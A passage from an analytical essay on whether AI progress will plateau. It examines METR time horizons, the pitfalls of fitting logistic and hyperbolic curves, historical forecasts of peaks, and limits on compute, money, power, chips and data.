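Naam's result looks different largely because he uses an 80% success threshold. If success falls with task length along a logistic curve, as METR assumes, and the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months, so Naam is right that the gap has widened, though not by much at 50% success. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, because agents improved most on the longer tasks.

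This calculation is rough, and its 80 percent figures are especially weak. They extrapolate to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the table, and because the published percentages are rounded, the small rise could actually be a slight fall or a doubling. Naam also estimates 16 minutes for October, but he first raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Comparing March with October doesn't show whether growth slowed after June. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

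Naam's choice of 80 percent may still have merit. A company can use an agent that fails half the time if checking the result is quick, but it needs one that rarely fails for a long chain of unsupervised work. If reliability on short tasks is improving slowly while success on long tasks climbs, AI could become much more impressive without becoming proportionately easier to leave unsupervised. OpenAI's earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), is consistent with this. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September publication needed at least one human intervention.

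Changes in the OpenAI figures may also partly reflect which tasks researchers give to agents, since researchers may choose differently as the agents improve. OpenAI itself warns of this, iXBT reports, and it affects Naam's argument and the replies to it equally. The effect could be large because success rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers moved a fifth of their requests from that kind of coding to monitoring, the average success rate would rise by about 11 points even if the agents hadn't improved. If they gave better agents harder problems, the average would understate the improvement.

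Success rates vary by category in a way that only partly fits Epoch AI's warning about checkable answers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists 69 percent success for communication, 58 percent for analysis, and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Agents did worse at programming than at writing reports, even though programming has the clearest tests of success and has received the most training. Code for a company's own systems has to work with a lot of other code, which benchmark tasks rarely require.

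METR has begun to test judgement more directly. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR would have to repeat these tests with later models to find out how fast AI is catching up on such tasks.

### Has any measure peaked?

| Measure | Recent speed | Is a peak in speed visible? |
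|---|---|---|
| ECI | 14 to 16 points a year, up from about 8 before 2024 | No, roughly constant since 2024 |
| METR's 50% horizon, in hours | More hours gained each year | No |
| METR's 50% horizon, in percentage terms | Doubles every 3 to 4 months, down from about 7 | Unclear, because the tasks have changed |
| Mathematics index | 2 to 3 times as fast for reasoning models | No, up to April 2026 |
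| WeirdML V2 | Constant | No |
| Anthropic's index | About 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | No |
| Success on real tasks at OpenAI | Rose strongly from March to October 2026 | The series is too short |
| Tasks requiring judgement | Unknown | No trend to examine |

The ECI's constant speed is the evidence most compatible with a peak. A logistic curve is almost straight near its midpoint, where its speed stays within 10 percent of the maximum for about 1.3 times the curve's time scale, w. If w were the 4.33 years that Jin and colleagues fitted to the count of AI systems, that period would be nearly six years. The two years of steady gains since 2024 could therefore be part of a trend that continues for decades or of an S-curve passing its midpoint.

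## Can a turning point be found before the curve has bent?

An S-curve with a nearby ceiling and one with a distant ceiling start out almost identical. An example is a pair of logistic curves that both have a time scale w of one year. One has a ceiling of 100 and its midpoint at year 5, and the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and its midpoint at year 7.3.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Gap |
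|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 12% |
| 4 | 26.9 | 35.6 | 32% |
| 5 | 50 | 91 | 82% |
| 6 | 73 | 214 | 193% |
| 10 | 99 | 937 | 843% |

If each measurement is off by about 10 percent, nobody can reliably tell the curves apart at year 3, although one will end up ten times as high as the other. The gap becomes clear around year 4, a year before the lower curve reaches its midpoint, where it grows fastest. With errors of a factor of two, as in METR's time horizons, a single measurement would not be enough to tell the curves apart even at year 5.

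The formula shows why. Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is approximately

L(t) ≈ K × exp(-M/w) × exp(t/w)

The ceiling K and the midpoint M appear only in the product K × exp(-M/w), which is 0.67 for the first curve and 0.68 for the second. Early data can determine that product, but many pairs of ceiling and midpoint give the same value. A curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint 2.3 time scales later still passes through the same early points. With the 4.33-year time scale that Jin and colleagues fitted to AI systems, that delay is ten years.

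The uncertainty is also lopsided, because early data can put a lower limit on the ceiling but not an upper one. A curve with the same start and a ceiling of 20 would be at 8 in year 3, well below the 12 or 13 in the table, so the data rule it out. They don't rule out a ceiling of 1,000 or a million, or no ceiling at all.

Both curves in the example also share a known time scale, w. A real forecaster has to estimate w from the same few points, which makes even more combinations possible.

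Ge and colleagues say in a footnote that they mainly wanted to estimate the inflection point, not forecast accurately. But on a logistic curve, estimating when the inflection occurs also determines the ceiling, which is twice the curve's height at that point.

### How much of the curve is enough?

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to test how accurately an S-curve's ceiling can be estimated from part of the curve. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Modis later gave the confidence level as 95 percent. But growth is fastest at the midpoint of a logistic curve, so data up to that point can only confirm the peak as it happens.

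The rule is hard to apply because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling also doesn't know how much of the curve the data cover. On the curve Jin and colleagues fitted, AI's third wave had reached 42 percent of its ceiling by 2023, nearly enough for the rule. If the true ceiling were 3,000 systems, the wave would have reached only 23 percent of it. The rule also accounts only for errors from noisy data and assumes that the growth is logistic.

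Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, adds that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, Modis, who had by then fitted logistic curves for 22 years, usually makes several fits that weight the data differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low ten years later. This was within the expected error, as he points out, but it was also in the direction of the known bias.

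The same article contains a riskier forecast. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and the two gave very different forecasts. He preferred the second and thought Microsoft's niche might be about half full, which on a cumulative curve means that revenue was near its peak. Microsoft's revenue then rose from about $51 billion in the 2007 financial year to about $282 billion in 2025. Modis had allowed an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became a different "species", and perhaps its move into cloud computing qualifies. But if forecasters can decide afterwards that a company has become a new species, almost no outcome could prove the forecast wrong.

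### Epidemics that slow down without peaking

Epidemiologists understand what drives epidemics much better than AI forecasters understand what drives AI growth, and they still struggle to predict a peak. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues concluded that no one could have forecast the peak of Spain's first Covid-19 wave while cases were still rising.

In the model, some healthy people go into confinement each day and some confined people come out. As confinement takes effect, the growth in cases slows. If enough people stay confined, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and cases peak and fall. If too few do, cases settle into a second, slower exponential and keep rising until the virus starts to run out of people to infect.

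The curve bends whether cases are heading for a peak or only growing more slowly, so you can't tell from the bend which will happen. With typical estimates for Spain, cases in the model double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually every 31 days, but confinement doesn't make them peak. In those estimates, 0.7 percent of confined people leave confinement each day. If only 0.3 percent left, with everything else unchanged, cases would peak. No one could have measured such a small difference in March 2020.

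Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March and estimated a 26 percent probability that confinement would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which may have brought about the peak, so the outcome doesn't show that the forecast was bad. A forecaster who simply fitted an S-curve would have predicted a peak with certainty, because every S-curve levels off.

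Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also generated artificial data from their own model, with no measurement error. Fits to the rising part of the curve still produced a wide range of forecasts, and adding more data did not always narrow it. Even three weeks after Spain's real peak, estimates of when cases would fall below 1,000 were spread over about three months.

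One criticism of logistic curves is that they can't represent growth that slows without stopping. AI progress might follow that pattern, settling into a slower exponential, if spending on computing power grew more slowly. A logistic curve fitted during the transition would then show a plateau that never comes.

Forecasts improve quickly once the turning point has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits a flexible S-curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The study could detect the outbreak's three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. For the second phase, which turned on 24 May, the estimated final number of cases changed as follows:

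| Data up to | Estimated final cases | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200–247 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241–302 |
| 2 June | 250 | 246–253 |
| 6 June | 249 | 247–250 |

The first range just misses the final estimate, although it uses data from after the turn. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* finds much the same for Zika in Brazil, where the estimated size of the epidemic stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. It also suggests improving the forecast with biological knowledge that fitting to case counts could not have supplied. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers drop sharply by May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then.

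### Peaks that came, and some that didn't

The closest historical parallel to the AI fits is from 1920, when Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic curve to the United States census from 1790 to 1910. The curve's inflection point was in 1914, just after their last data point, and its ceiling was 197 million people. Its values for 1920, 1930, 1940 and 1950 were all within 4 percent of the census. The baby boom and, later, more immigration then pushed the population above the curve. The population passed the ceiling in the 1960s and is now above 340 million.

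Pearl and Reed's curve would have passed any reasonable test on new data for 30 years, but its ceiling was far too low. Curves with very different ceilings can stay close together for a long time, so accurate predictions in the middle of a curve are weak evidence about its ceiling.

In 1956, when American oil output was still rising, the geophysicist M. King Hubbert forecast its peak by also using estimates of all the oil that companies would ever extract. He drew bell-shaped curves for output and made the area under each equal to an estimated total. With a total of 150 billion barrels, the forecast peak came around 1965, and with 200 billion, around 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years, so even a rough estimate of the total gave a fairly precise date. Hubbert later put the method in logistic form.

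American output peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day, somewhat higher than Hubbert's curve, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it profitable to extract oil from shale. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's forecast of a peak had held for almost half a century, but the total he used left out oil that nobody could yet extract at a profit. His forecast for the whole world was less accurate. It put the peak around 2000, but by then output was roughly twice the peak level he had forecast, and it kept growing.

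*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) gives another example of a forecast peak that occurred. In the marketing scholar Frank Bass's model, people buy a new product partly on their own initiative and partly because others already have it, until the market is full. The model predicted the size and timing of peak sales well for products that already had a sales history. Bass also used it to forecast that American sales of colour televisions would peak around 1968, while manufacturers were preparing for much more growth. Sales levelled off at about 6 million sets in 1968 and 1969, and fell in 1970.

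But sales soon rose to new records as prices fell and households replaced old sets or bought second ones. These records don't refute Bass's model, which covers only first purchases, but a manufacturer who had expected a permanent decline would have been badly wrong. *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales* (2023) warns that early data can also mislead, because companies often have only five to ten yearly figures and noise in so few points can seriously distort the predicted date of the peak.

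Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power by expecting it to level off. In 2010 the main scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2024. The world got there around the beginning of 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had about ten times as much. Later editions of the IEA's outlook also projected that growth would level off too soon, according to a chart in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

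The IEA describes its outlooks as scenarios based on stated policies, not as forecasts, which partly excuses their errors. But even detailed models of the energy system evidently underestimated how far growth would lower the price of solar panels, and how far those lower prices would add to growth. A forecast based on causes can be as wrong as a fitted curve if it leaves out the most important cause.

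### Stalls that look like ceilings

Many technologies don't follow a single S-curve. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced 14 technologies in lighting, printers, monitors and computer memory in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). Performance typically stayed the same for long periods and then jumped. Each flat period, like the stalls in Intel's chips, could have been mistaken for the technology's limit.

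*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) introduces a forecasting model called Step And Wait. One part predicts how long a technology will stay at its current level, and another predicts how large the next improvement will be. Both use the technology's own past and the record of other technologies, so the model can make a forecast even for a technology with no history of its own.

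Sood and colleagues tested Step And Wait on 25 technologies from six markets. They held back the last five years of data for each technology and predicted them from the rest. Step And Wait beat the traditional models, including the Bass and Gompertz S-curves. For a fair comparison, they also built versions of the rival models that could use data from other technologies, as Step And Wait does. Exponential growth did no better as a general law, and did not hold for every technology even within one market.

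Some of the flat stretches may come from the data, which recorded the best product on sale each year. If a company held back an improved product, the technology would look stalled. Five years is also too short to test a prediction about a ceiling. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a few flat years in AI as a plateau, or one big jump as a new trend. A forecaster would need to know how long such pauses usually last in AI, and there have been few to learn from.

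### Curves that go to infinity

The opposite mistake is to fit a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The usual choice is a hyperbola:

H(t) = A / (t₁ - t)^q

Here t₁ is the date at which H becomes infinite, and q determines how abruptly that happens. With q = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking paper that fits hyperbolas to several measures of AI, gives the standard reason to expect such growth. Better AI helps people build better AI research tools, which lead to still better AI. We can't tell from a fitted curve whether that feedback is strong enough to produce such growth.

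Soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, a forum user fitted this formula to METR's time horizons. The date of the singularity depended heavily on q:

| Exponent q | Date at which the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The exponential had a smaller error than the hyperbola when both curves were fitted the same way. In the original post, the total squared error was 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential. But another user checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors without logarithms. When the second user fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also had the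 smaller error when both fits used logarithms. The first user agreed and added a correction to the post.

Ge and colleagues' comparison of a logistic curve with METR's exponential had the same flaw. The exponential did worse than a curve that levels off in their comparison, and worse than a curve that goes to infinity in the other.

A second problem with the hyperbola was that its fit kept improving as the exponent q increased, up to about 40. A hyperbola with such a high exponent is almost an exponential over the years covered by the data, and it would not reach infinity for about another twenty years. The early dates for reaching infinity came from restricting q to small numbers, which the author justified partly by analogy with physics. The horizon was still a few hours when the first date in the table passed, and somewhere above 16 hours when the second did.

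An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite number of AI systems, though, because it would only mean that a model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the horizon is probably hyperbolic if AI is compared with human reliability, and that METR's fixed success rate understates progress. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could match them at every length without reaching 50 percent on the longest ones. A critic replied that the horizon would more likely stay exponential until the last few doublings. The curve looks almost the same under both views for most of its length, so it is hard to tell from existing data which is right.

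### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Todd includes his own forecasts, which were mostly more optimistic than average.

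| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
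| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

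Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes an unusually fast path to very powerful AI, though its revenue figure was too low. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP so far. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts of the length of real research tasks that AI can complete have been much too fast.

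Todd attributes his errors mainly to the acceleration in 2024. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar compromise. The long-run trend pointed to a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecast was raised to 24 hours in case the recent pace continued. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and the piece concludes that the forecast was too low.

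The many misses are not independent, because most of them go back to a single event, the change of pace around 2024, which affected mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Forecasters who expected the old trend to return would have been wrong on nearly every question, and right on nearly every one if it had returned. Todd's results are good evidence that progress did not slow down between early 2025 and autumn 2026, but much weaker evidence of how well anyone can forecast the 2030s or of the direction of the next surprise.

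### As long again as it has already lasted

For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends defaulting to Lindy's Law, under which a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has, because we probably aren't seeing it at a special moment, such as just before its end. A geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago could easily erupt again within the hour, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if one that last erupted 100,000 years ago did so.

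Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which gives it seven more years. He adds that, under a Pareto distribution, the chance of it ending within two years is 22 percent. That figure corresponds to a simple formula:

chance of lasting at least x more years = T / (T + x)

where T is how long the trend has lasted so far. With T = 7 and x = 2, this is 7/9, or 78 percent. The seven years are the median. (The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends would last extremely long.)

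The result depends heavily on the starting date:

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of a change within 2 years | Chance of a change by 2035 | Chance of a change by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 13% | 39% | 50% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 | 18% | 50% | 61% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 56% | 67% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 82% | 88% |

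None of these dates is clearly wrong. Someone who thinks deep learning has been one continuous trend would use 2012, and someone who wants to know how long the present pace will last would use 2024. Alexander acknowledges that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and that it isn't clear what a Pareto distribution means here.

With his own starting date, the rule gives a better than even chance that the trend will change by 2035. That result conflicts less with Jin and colleagues' forecast than the title of his essay suggests. But a "change" could be an acceleration or a moderate slowdown as well as a plateau, and the rule gives no separate probability for a plateau.

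The assumption that we see the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to study a trend after it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. And specific knowledge about a trend should override the default. American oil output had been growing for 97 years when Hubbert made his forecast, so the formula would have given only a 13 percent chance of a peak within the next 14 years. Hubbert's estimates of how much oil was in the ground were much more useful than the age of the industry.

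### What would make a fit believable?

Modis considers an S-curve appropriate when something can multiply and competes for a limited resource. Otherwise, he accepts a good fit over a large part of the curve. Anyone trying to find the turning point in advance can't use this second test, so they have to get the ceiling from something other than the fit.

A forecaster can find the turning point for ChatGPT's users before the curve has bent by fixing the ceiling at the number of people online and using the data only to estimate the timing. In the example with the two curves, someone who knew that the ceiling was 100 could date the midpoint from the year 3 measurement alone, and a 10 percent error in that measurement would move the date by only about six weeks. Nobody has a comparable ceiling for the number of notable AI systems or for the time horizon. An independent ceiling must also apply to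 the right quantity, as the shale boom showed.

The forecast must also succeed on data that the forecaster did not use. When each curve is refitted as new data come in, as in Epoch AI's test, the estimated ceiling should stay roughly the same. If it keeps rising, the fit is merely placing the ceiling a little above the latest measurement. Ge and colleagues' single curve would probably have shown this pattern, since just one additional model exceeded its ceiling.

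Pearl and Reed's curve shows that passing such a test is not enough. A forecast of an AI plateau would be much more convincing if the fitted ceiling also matched a separate estimate of how far the available money, electricity, chips and data could take the technology.

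## Which inputs would have to stop growing for a plateau in the 2030s?

Another way to forecast a plateau is to look at the inputs needed to build better AI models. The main input is computing power, or compute, because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. Using more compute takes money, electricity, chips and data, so a shortage of any of these could slow AI progress. A forecaster has to estimate how fast each input is growing, when that growth must slow, and how much progress would slow as a result.

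Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examines these inputs and finds nothing that would clearly stop their growth before 2030. It doesn't look beyond that year, so it doesn't rule out a plateau between 2035 and 2040. Epoch AI has since become more doubtful about how long the growth can last.

### Training compute

The compute used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continues, the largest training run of 2030 will need as many calculations as the largest AI cluster of 2020 could have done in 3,000 years.

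Training runs are growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which can't go on indefinitely. In 2025 a leading run occupied about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasted. Total capacity tripled that year. If both kept growing at their current rates, a single run would occupy a quarter of world capacity around 2030 and all of it about three years later. The limit would come sooner, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving their users.

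The leading companies face a similar limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of it. If the two started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

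The fivefold growth of training runs would end, probably between 2028 and 2033. The new rate would depend on how much the world spends on chips and how many it can make and power. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, since chips would keep improving and a company can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

### Money

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70 percent a year, while the cash their businesses generate has been growing by about 23 percent. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cites Epoch AI's projection that spending would overtake this cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after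 capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

A company can spend more than it earns if investors lend it the difference or buy new shares, and Alphabet recently raised $85 billion this way. But investors will want a return. For the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), Stanford University asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November 2026, the panel found that "AI is not yet paying its way". It could not see AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

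Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion for three years. But the AI chip performance that a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continues, flat spending would still buy about 1.5 times as much new compute each year as the year before.

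Analysts have underestimated AI spending before, and raised their consensus forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at how Anthropic pays for its data centres and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, and a company that grows so fast can find lenders. The Information, however, calls capital the main bottleneck, with as much as $7 trillion needed by 2030. The claim appears in its introduction to a panel of executives from three firms that raise large sums to buy AI chips and rent them out, so they feel any shortage of capital first.

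The size of the world economy sets a firmer limit. AI capital spending was approaching 1 percent of world output in 2026. If it grew 70 percent a year, it would reach about 10 percent of today's output in early 2031. Epoch AI estimates that if AI doubled what people produce in half of all remote work tasks, GDP would rise by 7 to 10 percent, which would barely cover spending on that scale. Unless AI speeds up growth in the whole economy, spending growth has to slow by the early 2030s, and the analysts expect it to slow in 2027.

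### Electric power

The record for electric power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts that improvement at roughly 40 percent a year, almost exactly the gap between the two rates.

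The largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts. If the trend continues, the largest runs of 2030 will draw about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power plants can produce. Epoch AI accepts that nobody may be able to organise a run above a few gigawatts by then. But a company doesn't need all its power in one place. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and developers can add their own supply fairly quickly with solar panels and batteries or with gas generators that bypass the grid.

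The world's total electricity supply is harder to get around than the limit at any one site. At full load, the 29.6 gigawatts of AI data centres in the AI Index would use about 1.1 percent of the world's electricity. *AI in 2030* had projected 1.2 percent for 2030, so construction is years ahead of that projection. If AI's power use doubled every year, it would pass a tenth of world electricity by about 2030 and need all of it three or four years later. Power use will therefore have to grow much more slowly in the early 2030s. Efficiency gains would soften the effect. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, a fixed supply of electricity could run about twice as much computing every two years.

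### Chips

Chips are the input whose growth has clearly slowed. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia ships its next generation of chips in volume.

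The main argument that chip supply will hold AI back concerns delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company has to wait for more compute at each level of spending:

| What the company needs | Spending on compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
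| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, state-of-the-art chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in spending. Longer waits slow growth because investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once. They prefer to increase spending in steps and see what each step earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would own or rent a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expects this around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

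Epoch AI lists several reasons why the effect might be smaller, including that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days and that investors may learn to judge a model's value from tests before it goes on sale. Evidence from 2026 also points to shorter waits. Epoch AI now finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years, the low end of its earlier estimate. Chip production can also rise quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total. That is at least as much computing power as all the H100s the chipmaker TSMC made in 2024.

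The physical limit on chip improvement is more distant. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis estimating that AI chips can become at least 50 times better. If they improve by 30 to 50 percent a year, they would reach a 50-fold improvement in 10 to 15 years, between about 2035 and 2040. Jin and colleagues expect their plateau in the same period, but because 50-fold is a minimum estimate, chips could reach their physical limit later.

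Jin and colleagues use the number of transistors per GPU as a proxy for computing power, but it captures only a small part of the growth in compute. Since 2018 most of the increase in training compute has come from using more chips at once, and companies have also trained their models for longer. Nvidia's B100 had about 1.7 times the performance of the H100, which came out a year and a half earlier. That is a gain of about 40 percent a year, while training compute grew by 400 percent. If transistor counts had stayed flat over those years, training compute would still have grown three- to fourfold a year.

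### Data

Language models' training datasets have grown about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that people have published between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of text (a token is a short word or part of a word). It estimates that the largest training runs could use all of this text before 2030, perhaps before 2027. The AI100 panel also believes that AI companies are running short of new, high-quality data.

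Companies can also train on images, audio and video, which might increase the public supply of data tenfold. If data use keeps growing 2.7-fold a year, this would delay a shortage by only a little over two years.

Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, could extend the supply of training data further. A model attempts a programming or mathematics problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful attempts. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly generated trillions of tokens this way from only tens of millions of tokens of human data, so the supply would depend mainly on compute.

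A model may be unable to generate examples of abilities it doesn't have yet, and generating examples works best where a computer can check the answer. A shortage of data might therefore slow or halt progress in areas such as legal judgement and project management but hardly affect mathematics and programming.

Jin and colleagues used the number of internet users as a proxy for data, but that number leaves out most of what determines whether AI companies will run short. Their curve for users approaches saturation after 2035, but AI companies could run out of human text years earlier because their demand grows much faster than the number of users. The supply of text also keeps growing after the number of users levels off, because people go on writing. And the number of users does not affect how much useful data a model can generate for itself.

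### How much would progress slow?

A simple growth account shows what these limits would do to AI's capabilities. It assumes that a capability score such as the ECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. In symbols,

speed of progress = k × (ln c + ln a)

where c is the factor by which training compute grows each year, a is the yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms, and k is a constant. Compute now grows fivefold a year. For algorithms, a common estimate is threefold, which means that developers need a third as much compute each year to get the same result. Effective compute therefore grows 15-fold. The ECI currently rises by 14 points a year, and at the usual 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, the account gives the following results:

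| Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Speed of progress | ECI points per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 100% | 14 | 4 months |
| 1.5× | 3× | 56% | 8 | 8 months |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 30% | 4 | 14 months |
| 1.5× | None | 15% | 2 | 29 months |
| None | None | 0% | 0 | Never |

The second row shows what would happen if spending levelled off as the analysts expect, chips kept getting cheaper, and algorithms improved as fast as before. Progress would slow to about its pre-2024 speed, when hardly anyone would have said AI had plateaued. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* reaches a similar result with slightly different numbers, finding that effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if investment stayed at a constant share of GDP.

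In the third row, algorithmic progress slows too, because researchers need large experiments to find improvements and the number they can run each year is no longer growing much. Overall progress would be less than a third as fast as it is now. People used to today's pace might well call that a plateau, but the time horizon would still grow more than 15-fold between 2035 and 2040.

Another version of the argument is that progress will slow between 2029 and 2032, once AI companies can't keep raising their budgets much faster than the economy grows. Progress would then be about a third as fast, so an improvement that used to take two and a half years would take about eight. Effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, which is between the second and third rows. Here too progress would continue, because cheaper chips keep adding compute even when budgets don't grow.

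The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted that AI would slow appreciably from 2027 onwards, but not yet in 2026, when a large amount of new compute was due to arrive. Part of his case is that recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which works only for a limited range of skills, and from letting models reason for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. He thinks METR's time horizon could keep rising regardless, because it is measured with little regard to cost. He predicted the strong growth of 2026, so it isn't evidence for or against his forecast for later years.

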